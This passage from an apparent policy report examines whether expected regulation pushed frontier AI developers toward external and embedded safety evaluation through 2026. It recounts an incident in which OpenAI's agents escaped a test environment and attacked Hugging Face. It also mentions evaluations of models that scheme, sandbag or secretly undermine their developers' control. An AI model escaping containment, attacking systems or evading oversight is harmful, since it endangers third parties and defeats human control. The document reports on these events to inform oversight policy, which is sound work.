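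More than a year after the law passed, Singer and colleagues still treat some basic questions as undecided, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters for outside evaluation because a framework that specifies which risks outsiders will test, and when, gives the Attorney General something to enforce.

SB 53 gives the state few tools for verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, and the Attorney General can sue, but the Act gives neither a right to test a model or order an outside test. Their first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers are due from January 2027. The Act doesn't require these reports to include a count of outside evaluations, so anyone who wants that number has to work through the system cards.

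An attack in July 2026 also exposed a gap in the rules on incidents. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 treats loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but it isn't obvious that the attack met that category's conditions.

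When California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack that November, he relied at least partly on older laws. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit claims public nuisance and breaches of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

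Whether or not the suit succeeds, developers in California face legal risks beyond SB 53's fines. A company that brought in more outside testers in late 2026 may have done so because of lawsuits like this one, and observers could easily mistake that for a response to the disclosure law.

### What the governor's experts recommended

Governor Gavin Newsom responded to the incidents with an executive order on September 18, 2026. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports that he told officials to speed up SB 813 and AB 1405 and to convene a group of experts. The experts were to consider, among other things, whether frontier developers should have to embed an independent verification organisation in their laboratories for regular audits and evaluations. They were also to consider whether such organisations should set the standard for verifying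 developers' frameworks, release reports and risk assessments.

The recommendations came out on November 18. California's Government Operations Agency developed the report in consultation with the experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The report recommends that the state set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

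This would be a duty to obtain outside evaluation, and it would be broader than the EU Code's. Signatories of the Code can usually wait until shortly before release to bring in outside evaluators, whereas in California they would start work while the company was still training the model. An embedded evaluator would be a natural way to provide this continuous oversight, although regular visits might be enough.

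CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group wants California to license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. The group also wants the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers, which currently choose their own. Its proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

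The proposal to assign evaluators addresses a problem that evaluators describe. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan saying she has heard much the same from others. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to the bond market before 2008, when sellers could shop around for a good credit rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

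Making evaluations compulsory may not make them better. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that test for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right about different companies. A law would probably help most with developers that now invite no outside evaluators, but a developer that already gives outsiders generous access might start treating the legal minimum as enough.

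None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce new bills from December 7, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. At the end of 2026, developers therefore had more reason to expect California to require external evaluation than at any time since the summer of 2025. They did not yet know how much access the evaluators would get, who would choose them, or when the requirement would take effect.

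## Did external evaluation rise before it was required?

OpenAI let at least one outside organisation test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and at least five test its reasoning model o3 in the spring of 2025. The EU's duties did not yet apply, so the expectation of legal duties could have contributed to this increase. Less is documented about other developers. The largest expansion of external evaluation came in the autumn of 2026, after models under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

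### Six releases

The table below counts an organisation as an outside evaluator if it is separate from the developer. This includes government institutes but not individual experts whom a developer hires for advice. The table lists an evaluation as a test if the organisation ran experiments on the model, and as a review if it only assessed the developer's own report. Findings count as published only if the evaluator released its own document. A summary in a system card does not count because the developer writes it. "Unknown" means that data is missing, not that the answer is "no".

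| Release | EU duties at the time | Outside organisations named | What they examined | Before release? Access and time | Own findings published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Not yet agreed | The team that became METR | Risky new abilities | Yes; not the final version; time unknown | Unknown |
| o1 (December 2024) | Adopted, not binding | METR, Apollo, UK and US institutes | Deception (Apollo); others unknown | Yes; access and time unknown | Apollo yes; others unknown |
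| o3 (April 2025) | Adopted, not binding | METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs, UK and US institutes | "Key risks", not itemised | Yes; early versions and launch candidates; time unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Binding for less than a week | METR, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Autonomy, scheming, laboratory biology, cyberattack | Yes; some testers had versions with fewer safeguards or saw chains of thought; time unknown | METR and Irregular yes; others unknown |
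| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Binding, no penalties yet | Apollo, UK institute | Unknown | Yes; less than a week | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Binding, no penalties yet | METR | Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (a review) | Review published in March, after release; access unknown | Yes |

The entries come from developers' statements, a survey and evaluators' publications, not from a complete set of system cards. They cover only two developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no rows because these kinds of sources do not establish who tested their flagship models. The table also stops before EU enforcement began in August 2026, so it cannot show whether testing jumped then.

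### Testing that began before the rules existed

The team that later became METR tested GPT-4 about nine months before EU negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models. It had also run informal trials with Anthropic. These exercises were modest, and the team wanted to experiment on the final version of GPT-4 and retrain it before anyone drew reliable conclusions about the model's risks.

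OpenAI may have expected some kind of regulation in early 2023, but it could not have been preparing for a specific duty to use outside evaluators, because no one had drafted one. External evaluation therefore did not begin because developers expected these laws, although that expectation may have helped it grow.

The number of external organisations testing OpenAI's models rose from one for GPT-4 to four for o1, but there were few evaluators to invite when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Three of the four that tested o1, the British and American institutes and Apollo, did not yet exist. OpenAI may simply have kept inviting the obvious candidates as more of them appeared.

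The rise from o1 to o3 is smaller. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the same four organisations and added Pattern Labs, a cybersecurity company now called Irregular. This was after the EU had adopted the AI Act and a few months before its duties became binding, when a developer preparing for the law would want to build up its evaluation routine. At the same time, OpenAI's models were becoming much better at the things these organisations test for.

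The EU Code asks signatories to have outside evaluators examine four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the main areas that outsiders covered for GPT-5, and manipulation of people is not among them. A developer working through the Code's list would presumably have looked for someone to test for manipulation. OpenAI's list may be incomplete, but it seems to reflect what evaluators knew how to test more than what the Code required.

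### Did outsiders get better access?

A developer could also respond to an expected law by giving the same evaluators more access. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-5. It gave organisations testing for biological and cyber risks versions with and without safeguards, and let several others read the model's chain of thought. OpenAI said reading it helped them notice scheming, or deliberate underperformance on a test.

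But deep access was still unusual. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside evaluators mostly sent prompts through an ordinary interface, rarely more than a few weeks before launch, and had rarely, if ever, seen chains of thought, model internals or even basic documents about training. OpenAI's account of GPT-5 shows that there were exceptions, and *Frontier AI Auditing* says that government institutes, METR and Apollo had more access than usual.

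Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for interpreting the Code. They suggest the lowest, sending prompts and reading the answers, for minor updates and low-risk models. So five months after the EU's duties became binding, outside evaluators typically had less access than these researchers thought appropriate for a major new model. If developers were preparing for the Code, they were mostly aiming to meet an undemanding interpretation of it.

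Anthropic gave METR access to its reasoning about risk. For a pilot report in 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had five passages left out of the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

No law required these reviews, and Anthropic was already giving METR more information before the July 2026 incidents or the EU's enforcement powers could have forced it to.

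### Counting tests or counting announcements

All these figures depend on what developers allow outsiders to reveal. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with evaluators, who sign non-disclosure agreements and need the company's written approval before publishing. Under the contracts, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several critical reports. Still, an evaluator could test a model without the public learning of it, so the true number of tests may be higher than the published record shows.

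Since January 2026, SB 53's disclosure duty has probably raised that minimum, whether or not the amount of testing has changed.

The best-known measure of openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each for whether a company disclosed a particular kind of information. The researchers invited the companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI. They then let companies respond to their scores.

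| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, OpenAI's score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, Meta's by 29, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5. Part of this decline is an artefact, because the researchers replaced many indicators and added new companies. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Rankings don't show this decline. Anthropic rose from fifth to second among the six companies scored in every edition, although it lost points in the last year.

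Only two of the 2025 indicators deal directly with outside evaluators. One is whether the developer discloses who evaluated the model before deployment, and the other is whether it discloses whom it contracted to evaluate risks. As worded, they cover the testers' names, not how much testing took place. Wan and colleagues report that only some companies let outsiders assess their models before release.

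OpenAI's overall index score fell during the period when it named more testers. So general openness is a poor guide to outside testing, and a falling score doesn't show that testing declined.

The index also allows a rough check on the EU Code. Companies that had signed it scored slightly higher than those that had not, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies, which the index scores separately from outside evaluation. This comparison is early, since the researchers finished scoring within about three months of the Code's publication, and companies that care about transparency may be more likely to sign.

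Ratings of safety frameworks show a similar gap between disclosure and outside checking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic's framework 90% for sharing evaluation results with the relevant people, but 50% for having third parties replicate its evaluations of safeguards. Anthropic had promised to publish key materials and consult experts, but these promises did not commit it to having anyone repeat the tests.

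The Future of Life Institute's survey, part of its AI Safety Index, comes closer to measuring testing. It asks each developer whether it commissioned outside tests of a specified model before release, which organisations ran them and which risks they covered. Developers supply the answers themselves, but a false answer would be fairly easy to expose because the named evaluator could contradict it.

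### The incidents of 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team first had two days on site and eventually six. The researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

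OpenAI had a specific disaster to investigate and needed people to believe the result. METR was an obvious choice because it had published a proposal on July 28 for how outsiders could investigate such incidents and what access they would need. The investigation was not a pre-deployment test, and OpenAI did not commission it because of a duty to use outside evaluators.

Some of that year's trouble happened during outside testing. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during two outside cyber evaluations. In one, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards to measure what the model could do. In the other, Irregular had meant to keep its tests isolated. Such accidents give a developer a reason, whatever the law requires, to bring evaluators onto its own premises, where it can watch the tests more closely.

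The pledges to embed evaluators came on September 12, when Dario Amodei made his proposal and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. CNBC (2026) reports that Amodei wrote after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology. But the Commission had also been able to fine developers since August 2, and in late August it had asked them about independent external evaluation. A company drafting its reply in early September had good reason to want more such evaluation to report.

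The dates cannot distinguish between these causes, but the content of the pledges helps. The EU Code requires outside testing only shortly before a model's release, and the American state laws do not require it at all. OpenAI's first embedded assessments concentrate on models during training and internal use, where the worst failures happened. A company trying to satisfy the existing rules would more likely have bought longer tests before release, or tests of the risks it had left out.

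So the incidents probably explain more of the autumn's expansion than the existing laws do, though they may have worked partly by changing what developers expected future law to require. After the Hugging Face incident, executives had good reason to think stricter rules were more likely, and embedding evaluators early would be a way to prepare for them or to argue that they were unnecessary. The theories of voluntary action would count this as anticipation, even though an accident prompted it.

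### What embedding means

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They can follow a model through its training, talk to staff, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They might also notice that the company is asking the wrong questions, whereas a conventional evaluator gets a nearly finished model and some questions to answer.

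Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, called the close arrangement between evaluators and developers a recipe for "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that evaluators who go to a company's Friday drinks will find it harder to criticise the company. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them.

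Both of his points seem right. Evaluators probably need to spend enough time with staff to learn what is going on, but leave before they start to identify with the company. Fixed terms and outside funding would help, as would a right to publish that does not depend on good relations with the company.

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on September 18 setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. The conditions are that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that payment should not depend on the findings. The same day, Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly. Direct payment does not break the letter's payment condition, though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better in the long run.

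### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
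3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of both the internal team and the outsiders.

The Accord's external layer is mainly an audit of the company's controls. An evaluator might run the model to see whether the monitoring catches bad behaviour, but the Accord doesn't require a test of what the model can do. It also doesn't define independence, set standards for the work or require publication. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, and no agency supervises it.

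This is roughly what Segerson and Miceli's model of agreements made under a threat would lead us to expect. Trump had praised the companies' "self-policing" and shown little interest in regulating them, so they had little reason to accept demanding terms from him. The Accord came 17 days after Amodei and Altman promised something more ambitious, so it cannot have caused their pledges. It may have mattered more for the other signatories, since it gave them a version of the idea that they could easily accept.

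The Accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. A company that sets up an external audit now could be preparing for such a law or trying to shape it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

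Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety committees said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared.

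OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. It also said their misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but it gave no details, so nobody outside the company can tell who is right. Companies have legitimate secrets, and a researcher who works closely with outsiders can misjudge what those outsiders are allowed to see. But even if an employer has good grounds for dismissing its main contact with an evaluator, it should expect other employees to become cautious if it never explains the violation.

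KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the researchers described a chilling effect already felt by their former colleagues, and that Balesni feared OpenAI would use the episode to cut its ties with METR. OpenAI did not cut those ties; METR was one of the four assessors it announced in November. The chilling effect is harder to check, because a developer could sign more agreements with evaluators while its staff told them less, and a count of agreements would not show that staff were sharing less.

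### What had been delivered by December

Anthropic moved first, reporting on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI announced its four assessors on November 16 and presents them as a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Developer | Evaluator | Work | Known terms |
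|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | Testing models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; details still unsettled at the announcement |
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; METR publishes the results |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Not specified | Not specified |
| OpenAI | Apollo | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
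| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a separate test of its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed; the monitoring test only preliminarily agreed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

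Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. It is unclear what Google, Meta and xAI did after signing the Accord. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* lists Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as participants in a 2026 METR study, but not xAI. Meta was not keeping a promise under the EU Code by taking part, since *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it had refused to sign the Code.

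Altman had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

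OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI can often approve the individual members of an assessor's team. A company needs some control over who sees its most valuable secrets, but if this power lets OpenAI avoid a critic, it goes well beyond checking for security risks. There is no evidence so far that OpenAI has used it that way.

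Apollo obtained some protection against being misused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) particularly emphasizes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but cannot request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to do so.

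That last right is valuable because a reader who learns that OpenAI declined to confirm several statements about its monitoring will draw conclusions even without seeing them.

Goodfire may not count as an external evaluator. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI without being OpenAI employees, which fits the definition of external evaluation, but their main job is to help OpenAI's own researchers improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Leaving Goodfire out would lower the count of OpenAI's embedded evaluators from four to three.

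By December, both companies had provided access, and Anthropic's came closer to the original pledge. Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March 2027, and it will be hard to judge whether the access was good enough until the reports appear.

### The reasons developers give

Developers mostly don't mention expected laws, although they might be expected to if those laws were why they tested early. In February 2025, six months before the EU's duties became binding, OpenAI (2025) presented its safety work as fulfilling voluntary commitments from the international AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. In a long account of external testing that November, when the EU's duties had been binding for three months, OpenAI explained that outsiders catch blind spots, confirm the company's claims and build trust, but it named no law.

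Anthropic's October 2026 update gives a more specific reason. Anthropic wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Outside evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude. Anthropic mentions the White House Accord and its own earlier pledge, but presents neither as a legal obligation.

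OpenAI likewise linked its November assessments to the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this as an admission that political pressure forced it to act, while Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI says only that the assessments also support its commitments under the Accord, which is weak support for either reading. California's lawsuit, which became public at about the same time, can't have prompted the programme, because OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising the contracts.

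These statements are weak evidence that companies were not preparing for expected legal duties. A company gets more credit for testing that looks voluntary, so it has a reason not to mention the law even if its lawyers started the project.

OpenAI names the law in one place, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says its purpose is to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53 and the EU Code. On outside evaluation, the framework says only that OpenAI "may" seek input from external experts, and that this "may" include independent evaluators. OpenAI had been using outside evaluators for more than two years when it published the framework.

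The law therefore seems to have prompted the document but not the testing, and the document commits OpenAI to less than the company already does. SB 53 penalizes broken promises, which gives OpenAI a reason to promise less. The document is also only a public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the EU, and OpenAI may promise the AI Office more in the full version.

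## What happened when the 2023 US executive order was revoked

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. If developers had been inviting outside testers because of the order, they now had less reason to. Yet government testing of their models seems to have grown over the next 16 months. This is only modest evidence against the order being a main cause of outside testing, because the order never required developers to use an outside evaluator.

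### A duty to report results

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold the three state laws later used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³.

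Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from theft or tampering. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find a model's flaws, and what they had done in response.

NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report results only if they had run tests, because the requirement covered "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

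Some readers thought the order went further and required testing. The law firm Covington (2023) told clients that the order "requires red-teaming", and a critical paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also describes section 4.2 as imposing testing requirements. That reading is defensible for the period after NIST's guidance, since a company can't report a model's test results unless someone has tested it. But even then a developer could have used its own staff, because the order defines red-teaming as work that dedicated "red teams" usually do, and those teams can be employees.

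The order's legal basis may explain why it required only reporting. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president obtain information, require reports and inspect premises to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The Act is a much more natural basis for asking companies what they know than for making them hire an outside laboratory. The Mercatus paper objects even to using it for reporting, because the order was motivated partly by concerns that have little to do with defence, such as discrimination and lost jobs.

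### Commerce's proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. On September 11, it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting permanent. Every quarter, a company would have to tell Commerce about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that it had under way or planned for the next six months. Commerce would then send questions, including about red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

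Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or computing clusters. It noted that the lowest threshold in the order exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". So for most of the time the order was in force, the duty to report test results probably applied to models that companies were planning or training, and to few, if any, that the public could use.

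The rule would also have required little work. Commerce expected all the new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on it. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly two weeks of one employee's time per quarter. For a company that spends billions on computing, that is too little to influence how it tests its models.

IAPS, a Washington research institute, asked Commerce in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* to give third-party evaluators a larger role, including a voluntary way for outsiders to report. This would have brought the rule closer to external evaluation. Comments closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Commerce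 had issued no final version when Trump took office.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports but left in place Commerce's power to collect them, which came from the Defense Production Act through an older executive order. Commerce could in principle have sent out another survey the next day, but the new administration had just rescinded the policy behind it.

### Should testing have fallen?

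An expected legal duty gives a developer a reason to test early only if testing makes the duty cheaper to meet. Under the 2023 order it did not, since a developer without outside testers would have paid no more to comply than one with them. A developer that prepared only for what the order required would therefore have had no reason to start outside testing because of the order, and no reason to stop when it was revoked on January 20, 2025. This suggests that the revocation would not have caused the drop in external testing expected if the order had been driving it.

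The order could still have mattered as a first step towards stricter rules. It told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of overseeing models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, including "requirements for safety evaluations". A developer that took the prospect of such requirements seriously would have had a reason to build up its testing in 2024 and less reason to continue in 2025.

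The reporting duty may also have discouraged some testing, because a developer that found something alarming had to tell the government. If so, the revocation would have made testing more attractive. This effect was probably small at companies that wanted to know what their models could do, but it makes it uncertain whether to expect more testing or less after the revocation.

Trump had campaigned on repealing the order, so developers could expect the revocation once he won the election in November 2024. OpenAI released o1 a month later, and the US AI Safety Institute was still among its testers, although OpenAI had probably arranged the test before the election.

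### Government testing before and after

Testing by the federal government is the best place to look for a change, since it depended most directly on Washington. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. These agreements were voluntary and separate from the reporting duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier developers. In the autumn and winter of 2024, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1.

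| | Before January 20, 2025 | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duty to report test results | Yes, through a compulsory survey; quarterly rule proposed | No | No |
| Developers with announced testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Models known to have gone to the US institute before release | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), o1 | o3 | GPT-5.5, and others not named |

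OpenAI released o3 three months after the revocation and listed the American institute among the model's testers. The new administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "under the guise of national security". The institute's main work hardly changed. It still tested models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put it in charge of such assessments.

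In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the older ones. Developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. The five companies with agreements did not include Meta, although Tom's Hardware described them as every major American frontier laboratory.

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but it didn't divide the total by year, so the change in pace can only be estimated. The first agreements were about 20 months old, and fewer than five of those months came before the revocation. At a steady pace, about nine of the 40 evaluations would date from before it. For the pace to have slowed afterward, the institute must have completed more than nine in those first months, when it had agreements with just two companies. That is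 possible, especially if it counted several tests of one model separately, but it seems more likely that the pace increased under Trump.

Public knowledge did not grow as clearly. *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, an article in the Romanian outlet Jurnalul, reports that officials would not say which models they had tested or which terms they had changed. OpenAI confirmed that it had supplied GPT-5.5 before its release. Most of the other evaluations appear publicly only as a number in a press release.

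Testing by private organisations did not visibly fall either. OpenAI named at least as many outside testers for o3 and GPT-5 as it had for o1. Contracts signed in 2024 might explain why o3 had so many testers, but hardly the new agreements signed in 2026.

### Why testing could have continued anyway

The revocation is an imperfect test of how legal duties affect developers, because they had other reasons to test their models. When Trump revoked the order, the EU's duties were due to become binding in a little over six months, and the drafters of the Code were already working on a commitment to use outside evaluators. In California, a state senator had introduced SB 53 thirteen days earlier, though it was then only a statement of intent. Developers had therefore lost a federal duty that did not require outside evaluators, but they could still expect a European one that might, so a company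 preparing to comply with EU law had no reason to slow its testing.

The models were also becoming more dangerous, which made testing more useful whatever the law required. Much of the alarm in spring 2026 was about Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered far ahead of others in cyber capabilities. Government testers know classified details about weapons and attacks that most private evaluators don't. NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, praised CAISI's national security expertise as a complement to the company's own tests. Microsoft had an obvious interest in being polite to the government, but the reason she gave is plausible.

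The biggest problem for the comparison is that the institute survived. Developers could therefore keep the same contacts and much the same routine. Had it closed in January 2025, government testing would have stopped however keen the developers were. Its survival was not guaranteed, as it had no permanent basis in law, and in spring 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic.

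Developers may also have wanted to stay on good terms with an administration that could hurt them. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that saw this happen to a rival might offer its models for testing even if it did not expect a testing law.

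Because many other factors were involved, the revocation suggests only that developers did not need a federal reporting duty to keep testing with outsiders. The government probably lost information, however, because the order had applied to every company above the threshold, whereas only OpenAI and Anthropic had announced agreements before May 2026. For over 15 months, the government had no comparable way to learn the results of Google's or xAI's tests unless those companies chose to share them, although SB 53 made some results public from January 2026.

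The order did not require developers to obtain outside evaluation, so its revocation can't show how they would react to losing such a duty. California's dropped audit requirement is a closer case, but those audits would not have started until 2030, and most companies would therefore not yet have been spending money on them in 2025. A better test would be a country adopting a duty like the one in the EU Code and withdrawing it shortly before it took effect, while the evaluators stayed in business.

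### The June 2026 order

By May 2026, the administration that had revoked Biden's order was considering tougher rules. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that Mythos might lead it to require reviews of new models before release. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump was due to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". His former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called him. According to CPO Magazine, the abandoned draft had more compulsory elements and allowed up to 90 days for a review.

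Trump signed a milder version on June 2. The White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. This happens before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, so it could be well before the public release. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes compulsory licensing or preclearance.

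| | 2023 order | Abandoned draft of May 2026 | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes | In part, reportedly | No |
| What the government receives | Test results and security information | Access to the model for up to 90 days | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models | Those above a classified cyber threshold |
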